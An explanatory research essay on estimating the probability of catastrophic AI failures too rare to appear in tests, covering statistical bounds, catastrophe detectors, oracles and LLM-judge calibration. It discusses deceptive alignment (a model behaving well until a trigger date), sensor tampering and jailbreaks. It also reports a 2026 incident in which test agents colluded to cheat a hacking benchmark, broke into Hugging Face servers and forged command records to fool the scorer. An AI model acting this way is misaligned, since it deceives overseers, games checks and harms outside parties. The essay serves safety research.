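# Specifying and Estimating Catastrophic AI Failures Too Rare to Appear in Training or Tests

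## The probability in question, and why tests and examples do not supply it

Developers usually judge an AI system by its average performance, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or of coding tasks it finishes. This is a sensible measure for most errors, because fewer errors mean less harm. It is a poor measure for a few possible failures, because no number of good answers would make up for one of them. Helping one person release a pandemic pathogen would be such a failure, even for a system that had given a billion people useful advice.

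Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* both define a catastrophe as behaviour that must not occur even once in deployment, whereas the harm from ordinary errors can be averaged over many uses. Christiano's example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what their designers intend, sets a higher threshold. It treats a car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe.

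### The quantity to estimate

The Alignment Research Center sets out the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant. Write M for the assistant, x for the description of a project, and M(x) for the action that M proposes. The assistant should help with all sorts of projects and must never propose an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Suppose that someone has constructed a catastrophe detector C, a procedure that takes a proposed action and returns 1 if the action counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the project descriptions come from a stated source, the input distribution D. The quantity of interest is then

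P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

The probability in question is the probability that the assistant, given a project from D, proposes something that sets off the detector. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call estimating this probability low-probability estimation when it is too small to measure by random sampling.

The set-up assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that some useful assistant never sets it off. It also assumes that it is practical to run C during training but not on every action after release. If developers could run it on every action, they would block the bad ones, and the probability would matter much less. (In an emergency with no safe fallback, though, stopping the system may itself be catastrophic.) Christiano likewise assumes that a human reviewer has no time to inspect each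 action before the system takes it.

### Three ways for a failure to be rare

Some failures are rare because the input that causes them is rare. For example, a model might always fail on a particular query that almost nobody sends. Wu and Hilton study this case. Their models always output the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word), so each input has exactly one output, and the only randomness is in which input x is drawn.

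Other failures are rare because the output is rare. Language models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so an ordinary query may produce a catastrophic answer once in a million runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) both start from this randomness, and the second is motivated by the risk that an agent will one day delete a production database. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that sampling the model's output for that query produces the target behaviour. They find that it is often small but above zero, even for queries that the model nearly always refuses.

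A failure rate of one in a million can therefore mean that one query in a million fails every time, or that every query fails once in a million runs. A developer who draws one answer per query expects the same number of failures either way. But running a single ordinary query enough times will expose a rare output, whereas a tester can find a rare input only by trying it. The distinction hardly matters for the mathematics. Hilton (2025) points out in the talk *Low probability estimation* that one can treat the random bits used in sampling as part of x, which makes M deterministic again.

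Some failures have no examples in any data. For instance, nobody has transcripts in which an AI system successfully proposed the doomsday device. Such a failure may also depend on a rare input or output, which would leave a developer unsure how often C returns 1. The lack of examples also makes the developer unsure what C should be.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a developer runs n independent tests on inputs from D, and C returns 0 every time. If the true probability of failure is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

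(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983, and calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts. Smaller samples can rule out only higher rates. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives exact upper limits on the event rate for two of its own clean results, 13.9% for no events in 20 cases and 5.4% for none in 54.

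The usefulness of a bound depends on how often people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. A billion queries a day is a cautious estimate for a popular model. Jones and colleagues put the number of queries to deployed language models in the billions per day, compared with hundreds or thousands in test sets. OpenAI alone claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

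| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day still possible at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column shows how many failures the tests cannot rule out. It is not a forecast, and the true number may well be zero. To bound the expected number below one a day by counting failures in tests, a developer needs about 3 billion clean tests, three times the day's queries. The same ratio holds for any period, so bounding the expected failures of a whole deployment below one takes about three times as many clean tests as the deployment has queries.

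Even one expected failure a day is a lax standard for something that must never happen. If queries fail independently at a rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a day of a billion queries is 63%. A 99% chance of getting through a year without any failure requires p below about 3 in 100 trillion. Showing that p is this low takes some 110 trillion tests without a failure, or three centuries of testing at a billion tests a day.

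Kaur reaches the same limit by asking how much a test without failures should change someone's belief. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get through that many without a failure as a model that fails once in 2,000. For failure rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the ratio is 0.997, where 1 would mean no evidence at all. The same result therefore becomes less informative as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur does not conclude that testing is futile. If a procedure draws harm from a dangerous model nine times in ten and from a safe one only one time in ten, a single trial without harm provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 passive prompts would in the comparison between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But to design such a procedure, testers need some idea of what would trigger the failure.

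Wu and Hilton note that when the true probability is well under 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always 0, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. This difference matters a great deal for models that behave well on purpose during tests.

The formula also requires conditions that real evaluations often fail to meet. The n trials must be independent, and n must be reported. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published results, including an OpenAI figure that comes from repeated runs of a single task and a Gemini report that counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. Neither gives a usable value for n. A published "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule may not even mean zero events. Deployment must also resemble the test, because a bound on p for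 inputs from D applies only to D.

More refined statistics help with part of this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next output will contain a failure unlike any seen so far, much as an ecologist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and decides whether to continue testing. It is useful for a system that fails in many known ways and may also fail in unknown ones. When no test has failed, however, every failure is a new one, so the quantity is just p, and no valid 95% bound based on the count can be lower than the 3/n of the simple calculation.

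### Why examples leave the failure undefined

Even a developer who could run trillions of tests would need the classifier C to count the catastrophic outputs. The ordinary way to get a classifier is to train one on labelled examples, but here every example has the label 0. A classifier that always returns 0 fits these data perfectly, as does one that returns 1 for any plan to culture a dangerous virus, or one that returns 1 only for plans that mention uranium. In general, if k possible outputs lie outside the data, there are 2^k ways to label them, all consistent with the examples. The resulting classifiers differ only on these unseen outputs, which include all the catastrophic ones.

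A learning algorithm will still return some classifier, since every algorithm is biased towards some functions over others. If all the training labels are zero, it will most likely return the constant function, which is useless as a detector. Examples of smaller harms rule out some functions, but the classifier's accuracy on large harms then depends on how it generalises from small ones, and the data contain no large harms on which to test this.

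The Alignment Research Center ran into this difficulty in an earlier thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. Its developers train it so that the sensors show the diamond staying in the room. A clever thief could tamper with the sensors, and the developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. The Center considered several training methods that it hoped would generalize to such tampering, but concluded that they would not always do so. The argument concerns an imagined case and has not been tested by experiment, though the obstacle it describes is clear.

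Christiano avoids the problem by taking the definition from outside the data. He assumes an oracle, such as a human quality analyst, who can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including an invented one. Training against catastrophes can then begin before the system has acted in the world. Despite the paper's title, the method of Li and colleagues also needs a function that recognises a failure when one appears. The "unknown unknowns" it covers are failures that nobody listed beforehand, not failures that nobody would recognise on sight. Hilton, who works on estimation, likewise says that fully solving the formal problem would leave open how to define the catastrophe.

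Solving one of the two difficulties does not ease the other. If C outputs zero three billion times, there may have been no catastrophe, or there may have been one of a kind that C cannot detect.

### When a negligible probability matters

Ordinary training does not make up for what testing misses. It adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a score of how bad its outputs are over the training data. An event of probability p and loss L adds p × L to that average. If p is one in a billion, a catastrophe scored as a million times worse than a common mistake adds only as much as that mistake made once in a thousand inputs. Moreover, a run of ten million training inputs has a 99% chance of containing no such event, in which case the event adds nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes the highly undesirable outputs that models still produce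 on rare inputs to this averaging. Good behaviour on those inputs depends on the model generalising from other inputs, and nobody has checked that it will.

A per-query failure probability of, say, 10^-15 may seem too small to matter, since at a billion queries a day it amounts to one failure in about 2,700 years.

One answer is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in deployment and those used in training or testing. A model might fail whenever a query contains a certain odd string of characters, which appears in one test query out of 10^15. If somebody posts the string online and a thousand people try it the next day, D has changed while M and C have not, and a practically impossible failure has become routine. This is roughly what happens with jailbreaks, inputs that people design to get round a model's safety training. The Alignment Research Center observes that users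 often find them shortly after a release. Shift can also cause failures without an attacker. Wu and Hilton also mention goal misgeneralisation, in which a model has learned an aim that matched the intended one on the training inputs but departs from it on new ones. A trial release to a limited group gives developers more realistic inputs to test on, but as Jones and colleagues note, it does not cover later changes.

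The other answer is deceptive alignment, a hypothesised case in which a model plans to act differently later and so behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested. Hilton's example is a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and does something else entirely once it is. Testers could try to convince the model that 2032 had arrived by feeding it newspaper articles with altered dates, but an intelligent model would probably notice that the details do not fit together.

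The Alignment Research Center argues that even a very good deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to do harm and act on it. A benign model has no harmful intent to act on, and catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. Both models' probabilities of catastrophic action may be far too small to observe, but the deceiver's would be much larger, for example 10^-10 rather than 10^-20. An estimator that worked at that scale could therefore tell the two models apart even if neither had ever failed a test. The estimate would only need to be good enough to show that the model would deliberately do harm under some condition.

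The argument depends on the slips. A model might instead wait for one specific input that it expects to meet and that the testers cannot produce, and the Center concedes that its ideas for widening the test distribution would not catch every such case. Distribution shift raises a similar doubt about the whole approach. When a listener asked Hilton why the probability on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one, he replied that any method of training against bad cases has to come up with plausible situations first. That is fair, but it means the approach depends on choosing D well.

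Estimating and reducing this probability therefore requires four things. The detector C must come from a description of the failure, since there are no examples to learn it from. The input distribution D must give some weight to situations that testers cannot list one by one. The estimator must produce a number without needing to observe a failure. Finally, training must use that number, or a substitute for it, to make the failure less likely.

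## How a catastrophe can be described in advance

A developer can describe a failure they have never seen in roughly five ways. The most exact is a formal property of the output, such as the presence of a given word. The developer can also use a fixed model's answer to a fixed question, written rules from which a model invents examples, or people's judgement. The most faithful way is to look at what actually happens in the world. Broadly, each method in this order captures more of what people fear and takes more resources to apply than the one before it.

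In one imaginary failure, an AI assistant writes the software that controls a pressure tank in a chemical plant. The software must open a relief valve whenever the pressure exceeds 10 bar, but the assistant hides a flaw in it. If the pressure sensor restarts between midnight and 1 a.m., the program keeps using the last reading from before the restart. The display then shows a safe pressure while the real pressure climbs, and the valve stays shut until the tank bursts.

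### Exact properties and fixed questions

In their experiments, Wu and Hilton use the simplest possible detector C, which returns 1 if the model's next token is one particular token. This check takes almost no computation and its result is unambiguous. They call the choice unrealistic, since a developer who feared a single token could filter it out. The behaviour that people worry about involves long outputs, or plans that a system carries out in the world. In the chemical plant, a detector of this kind could look for a command that switches off an alarm, but the hidden flaw contains no such command.

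Formal properties can express much more than this. An engineer could require the program to open the valve whenever the measured pressure exceeds 10 bar, and use proof software to check every possible state of the program. The flawed program passes, because the measured pressure never gets that high. To catch the flaw, the engineer would have to write the requirement in terms of the real pressure and include sensor restarts in her model of the plant, and by then she would already have thought of the failure.

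Vaguer failures can be defined by asking a model a fixed question. Wu and Hilton show how to define buggy code as a failure by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains any bugs, and counting a failure if the reply ends in YES. As long as the judging model, the wording of the question and the random numbers used to generate the reply stay the same, the same code always gets the same result, as it would with a token match.

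Comments on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique of the Alignment Research Center's plans by a former researcher there, take the idea further. If C is a neural network and D is the output of another network fed random numbers, the frequency of catastrophe is a purely mathematical quantity. A researcher at the Center replied that colleagues had considered this fully formal version and had not found it especially compelling, partly because restricting it to formal events limits its value.

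In the chemical plant example, GPT-4 would report bugs for many harmless slips, so even a very useful assistant would constantly set off the detector. It would be better to ask GPT-4 whether the program could leave the valve shut while the tank is above 10 bar. This takes one call to GPT-4 per program, and it catches the flaw if GPT-4 works out what happens after a restart. If GPT-4 overlooks the restart, the detector counts the program as safe. The detector may also need to see the request as well as the program, because a limit of 10 bar may be right for one tank and fatal for another. The Alignment Research Center mentions this option.

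### Written rules and invented examples

Developers can put more detail into a set of rules than into a single question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content a model may and may not produce, for example about chemical weapons. A language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on these examples to screen users' messages and another to screen the model's answers. Developers who lack real examples of a failure can therefore produce invented ones from a description of it.

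Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Constitutional Classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets answers to most of the forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A later version cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and adds much less compute. Anthropic reports that it gave strong protection over 1,700 hours of attacks.

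These figures are good for a filter, but estimating a tiny probability requires far better ones. If most refusals of ordinary requests are false alarms, 0.05% means about one false alarm in 2,000 requests. A catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion would be almost impossible to pick out among so many false alarms. The attacks also tested only the kinds of harm that Anthropic had written into the rules.

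In the chemical plant, a rule could forbid code that suspends a safety function without warning the operators. A language model could write thousands of programs that break this rule, along with harmless ones that silence an alarm during announced maintenance. Whether a classifier trained on these programs catches the hidden flaw depends on how closely any of their flaws resembles it. If the language model doesn't generate examples involving sensor restarts, more examples may not help.

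### The oracle in "Learning with catastrophes"

People can recognise harms that nobody has written down. Evans's *Safe RL + Human Intervention* defines a catastrophe as an action that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched a learning agent play Atari games for four hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. When they were more complex, it only reduced their number, and the agent found situations that fooled the classifier. The paper concludes that the method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more challenging environments.

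*Learning with catastrophes* assumes a much better judge, the oracle described earlier. Christiano calls a transcript catastrophic when the agent makes a catastrophically bad decision and its observations are plausible enough that people have a right to expect it to cope. If saboteurs made every sensor in the plant send false readings, no controller could keep the tank safe, so the oracle should not call the transcript catastrophic even though the tank exploded.

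Christiano also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader of his essay pointed out that this cannot be true if the oracle looks only at outcomes and the environment may do anything. For any outcome that the oracle would condemn, one can imagine an environment that produces it regardless of what the agent does. Either someone must limit what the environment can do, or the oracle must judge the agent's actions as well. The reader suspected that judging the actions would come down to asking whether the agent could have known that they would cause harm. This makes the problem solvable, but it asks a good deal more of the oracle. (A later proposal, relaxed adversarial training, goes further still and asks for a verdict from only a partial description of the input.)

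Assuming that such an oracle exists is reasonable for crude failures, such as a program that locks the valve shut. Christiano rejects a human oracle for powerful systems because their catastrophic actions may look harmless to a person. He wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and can find out what that system knows about its own actions.

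A developer who had such a team might still need the system, because the team can be slow and expensive while the system is fast and cheap. Reviewers could spend a month on a program that the assistant wrote in a minute, and in that time one of them might well ask what happens after a restart. Still, hiding a flaw is often easier than finding one, and extra time helps less as the assistant gets more capable. The assumption is weakest for deliberate, well-hidden failures, where an oracle is most needed.

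### Judging by consequences

The actual consequences are the most faithful of the five standards, because a burst tank is a catastrophe whatever the code looked like, even if no rule, model or reviewer foresaw the cause. But a developer can apply this standard only after the harm has occurred. It therefore cannot be used to estimate P(C(M(x)) = 1) in advance, which requires judging outputs that nobody has used yet.

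Judging by consequences also means that a flawed program can pass by luck. If the sensor never restarts at night, the program may run for twenty years and look perfectly safe. A simulated plant would let the developer see the consequences without suffering them, but only if the simulator's designers had thought to include sensor restarts. The designers have to anticipate such events, just as an engineer writing a formal requirement does.

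### How good the detector has to be

The Alignment Research Center requires that the detector C have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that some useful model almost never trigger it. The Center admits it does not know how to build such a detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted model examine each of the stronger model's actions. The trusted model would have more time and could question the stronger model.

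Neither requirement demands perfection. Suppose that a model acts catastrophically with probability p, that C catches a fraction q of those actions, and that C raises a false alarm with probability f. When p is tiny,

P(C(M(x)) = 1) ≈ q × p + f.

An incomplete detector can still be very useful. In the earlier example, the deceptive model had p = 10^-10 and the benign one had p = 10^-20. If C catches only 1% of catastrophes and never raises a false alarm, the probabilities of C flagging a catastrophe are 10^-12 and 10^-22. Both are a hundred times too low, but anyone who could estimate them could still tell which model was dangerous.

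C needs some chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, however good its average performance. If C had no chance of catching one kind, a deceptive model that knew of the gap could restrict itself to those actions and appear benign. Training against C could make matters worse, since it would penalise only the catastrophes that C can detect.

The other problem is a false alarm rate that is too high. If f is 10^-9, the deceptive model scores 1.001 × 10^-9 and the benign one 1.000 × 10^-9, and no realistic estimator could tell them apart. The Center worries that some harmless actions might fool a detector as specially altered pictures fool image classifiers. Wu and Hilton conclude that C would need a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it "by accident". A demanding definition matters even more because they want an input distribution broad enough to include almost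 anything, and a model may produce odd outputs on odd inputs.

An honest programmer could easily forget about stale readings, so the hidden flaw in the plant is too easy to produce by accident to serve as the definition. The developer could instead count only cases in which the assistant leaves the same gap in the main controller, the backup controller and the alarm. If each gap arises by accident once in 1,000 programs, and the accidents are independent, all three will occur together once in a billion. An assistant that intends to destroy the plant will create all three. The new definition is harder to meet by accident, but it misses a single flaw that happens to be fatal. The one-in-a-billion figure would also be wrong if the assistant copied one piece of code into all three systems, because the accidents would no longer be independent.

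C may also be overcautious. It could flag every program whose behaviour depends on the time of day, even though most such programs are harmless. That would be acceptable only if the plant could manage with simpler controllers, because an assistant could then avoid every flagged program and still be useful.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has given catastrophe detectors a low priority because it thinks estimation methods are more likely to fail than the search for a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of its researchers, calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. The researcher wants a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores outputs or states of the world by how good they are. Such a function is harder to write than a catastrophe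 detector, which only has to pick out the worst cases.

Even a perfect definition of catastrophe might not help much if it takes too long to apply. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a fast chess program that often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search of all possible lines of play. The search defines good moves exactly but takes impossibly long. Matolcsi cannot see how anyone would match the program's workings to the search to explain why they agree, or to detect when the program plays badly on purpose. He expects a reliable but slow catastrophe detector to be similarly hard to use.

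### When only the model knows

An output can cause harm even if it contains no errors. Suppose the assistant writes a flawless control program and recommends a make of pressure sensor that it knows, from old maintenance records, sends stale readings after a restart. Reviewing the program would not reveal the danger, because it comes from a fact about the sensor that the assistant knows and the reviewers don't.

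The Alignment Research Center calls the problem of getting a model to reveal such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". Its standard example is SmartVault, the imaginary system that guards a diamond. In Matolcsi's version, a powerful predictor takes a starting situation and a set of proposed actions that no person can read, and predicts what the cameras will show. If the actions include tampering with the cameras, the predictor will correctly forecast that they will show the diamond still in place. It may well also have computed that the diamond will be gone, and the developers want it to reveal this.

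The developers could try training the predictor to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" in cases where they know the answer. But it would do equally well in training whether it learned to report where the diamond is or what a person watching the cameras would believe. These answers differ only when the cameras are wrong and nobody realises it, and the developers cannot label such cases correctly. A detector built on the predictor's answers might therefore miss the same thefts that people miss.

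The Center proposes estimating the probability of detectable tampering instead. Even a skilled robber, or the AI system itself, might get caught one time in a trillion. Developers who could estimate that probability could train the system to reduce it, and might produce a vault that protects its sensors without any examples of sophisticated tampering. In the formula above, q would be extremely small but not zero. The approach fails if the system can tamper flawlessly.

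The Center also hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are from actions that the model chose to look harmless. The method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would look inside the model for an unusual reason behind a normal-looking result. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can make this distinction. If a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the system shoots them down, the diamond stays in the vault for a very unusual reason. The detector may then raise the alarm even though the system did its job.

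One suggested remedy relies on the fact that half-finished tampering gives an incoherent picture. If the system alters only one of the two cameras, they will disagree, whereas half of an honest defence can at worst let the diamond be stolen. But if the robber is tampering with the cameras and the system is protecting them, half of that defence would also leave the cameras disagreeing, and the test would wrongly flag an honest system. Matolcsi says the Center has no solution to this, and according to the more recent account, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

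Developers who estimate probabilities still need to find out what information the model has. A deceptive model waiting for a signal may have an estimate of how likely the signal is to appear, which would be very useful to its developers. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) argues that extracting this estimate is much the same problem as extracting any other belief the model conceals.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

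In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was far from a catastrophe by the Alignment Research Center's standard, but it was a serious, unintended failure. Several definitions of bad behaviour were already in use by then.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security holes. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from behind the target's defences. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, largely about how to cheat, though they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test's scorer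 worked. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

ExploitGym's definition of success was exact but poor. Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without doing the intended hacking. They kept looking for other ways to cheat because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

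OpenAI also had network controls to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside, and the definition of bad behaviour behind them did cover the agents' escape to the internet. On June 27, before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the internal network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a software server as a message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call judged this part of the behaviour acceptable and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it, and restarted its cyber tests two days later.

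Trained classifiers played no part because OpenAI had switched off the ones that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. The models were also less likely to refuse such requests, according to OpenAI's first announcement. According to the technical report, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but a detector that flags all hacking is useless in a hacking test because every agent that does its assigned task triggers it. OpenAI needed to define unsafe behavior more narrowly, as hacking anything other than the assigned target.

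A model reading the agents' reasoning could perhaps have applied that definition, since METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. But at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained forged records of what an agent's commands had done. The forgeries METR noticed were small trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. Even so, the agents had begun to tamper with the record of what happened, as the Center feared SmartVault would do with its cameras.

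Christiano's oracle would probably have covered the case, because almost any reviewer would condemn a transcript in which an agent knowingly breaks into an outside company to cheat on a test. But somebody would have had to think of such a transcript beforehand.

The definition based on consequences eventually applied. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the event as an incident because a malfunction led directly to an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure. The entry is dated July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended.

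## Classifiers and language-model judges as stand-ins for the catastrophe

A search for a rare failure can produce millions of outputs, far more than people can read. Developers therefore use a judge, a trained classifier or language model that flags or passes each output. Judges are fast and cheap and can handle open-ended text, so they are the usual choice for the detector C. But a test with a judge counts flagged outputs rather than actual catastrophes, and the rarer the catastrophe, the less reliably the first count indicates the second.

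### What the flagged rate measures

Two probabilities describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an output that really is catastrophic. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags an output that is not. If a model produces a catastrophic output with probability p, then

flagged rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

In the previous section's shorter formula, q is the TPR and f is the FPR. The formula omits the factor 1 − p because that factor is almost 1 when p is tiny.

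Suppose p is 10^-7, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 10^-3. A billion outputs would contain about 100 catastrophes. The judge would flag about 90 of them, along with about a million harmless outputs, so about one flagged output in 11,000 would be a catastrophe.

The total number of flags would be almost useless for estimating p. This model would receive 1,000,090 flags on average and a model that never fails would receive 1,000,000, but either count would vary by about 1,000 by chance.

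The developer could ask people to check the flagged outputs. They would have to read about 11,000 for every real catastrophe, which a patient team could manage, but if p were 10^-12, they would have to read about a billion. Checking them also would not catch the catastrophes that the judge fails to flag.

### Correcting the count

Medical screening has the same problem, since a test for a rare disease mostly picks out healthy people. In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for language-model judges by solving the flagged-rate formula for p:

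p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a full procedure based on this formula. People label a calibration set of outputs, the developer uses those labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

The correction procedure works well at ordinary rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled answers. The raw share of accepted answers overstated a model's accuracy whenever that accuracy was below 75%, and the usual 95% interval around the raw share almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

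They also tried the procedure on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the procedure removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and for all seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined there, the correction did no better than using the same number of human labels alone.

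Rare events require a far more precise estimate of the FPR. The correction subtracts the FPR from the flagged rate, so any error in it carries over into the estimate of p. In the example above, the FPR is 10,000 times as large as p, so an error of just one part in 10,000 in the FPR produces an error as large as p itself. Measuring the FPR that precisely would take about 120 billion labelled harmless outputs, according to the variance formula from Lee and colleagues.

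A judge with an FPR well below 10^-7 would make the subtraction unnecessary, but someone would have to verify that rate. By the 3/n rule, confirming an FPR below 10^-7 takes about 30 million labelled harmless outputs, and the judge must flag none of them. At a minute per label, the labelling would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

The developer could avoid nearly all the labelling by running the judge on 30 million ordinary outputs and having people read only the ones it flags. If it flags none, the FPR must be low enough. However, 30 million is also the number of clean tests needed to bound p itself below 10^-7 by plain counting. Even if the estimator needs only a few hundred samples, someone still has to test its judge on tens of millions of outputs.

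The TPR is even harder to estimate. The procedure divides the number of catastrophes flagged in the calibration set by the total number of catastrophes in that set, which gives zero divided by zero if there are none. A moderate error in the TPR matters little. If a developer assumes 0.9 when the truth is 0.45, the final estimate is half as large as it should be. But nothing rules out a TPR of one in a million for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has seen, and the final estimate would then be about a million times too low.

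Invented catastrophes are the obvious substitute for real ones in the calibration set, and the correction seems suited to them. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if harmful outputs are much more common in the calibration set than in the test set. It requires only that the judge flag the same fraction of harmful outputs in both sets, and the same fraction of harmless ones. They consider this assumption reasonable because developers use the same judge and instructions for both sets. The assumption would fail if real catastrophes look different from invented ones.

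Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the assumption can fail even for exam questions. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers, where its TPR minus its FPR was 0.38, than in Gemma's, where the difference was only 0.09. (Zero would mean that the judge was guessing.)

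Gemma's true lead was about 5 points, but the raw scores put it 13 points behind. When Fiedler corrected the scores using one calibration set for both models, the estimate moved further from the truth, to 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies on the human labels when the judge is poor, put Gemma about 15 points ahead, three times its true lead.

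Fiedler recommends checking the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate for each model before trusting a correction. This is good advice for exam answers, although the check gave no clear warning in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. Nobody can run the check for catastrophes, because it requires labelled catastrophic outputs from every model.

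### Ten thousand samples per query

Testers looking for rare outputs often send the same query many times and count it as a failure if the judge flags any of the answers. If all n answers are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − FPR)^n.

A judge with a false positive rate (FPR) of 10^-4 wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average. If a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to a query, the judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one, so a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on most queries. The chance is 10% at an FPR of 10^-5 and practically 100% at an FPR of 10^-3.

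Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from five models. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with a small language model trained for this purpose by the makers of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful queries, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The share of queries with at least one answer counted as harmful ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. They report no comparison of the scores with human labels, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

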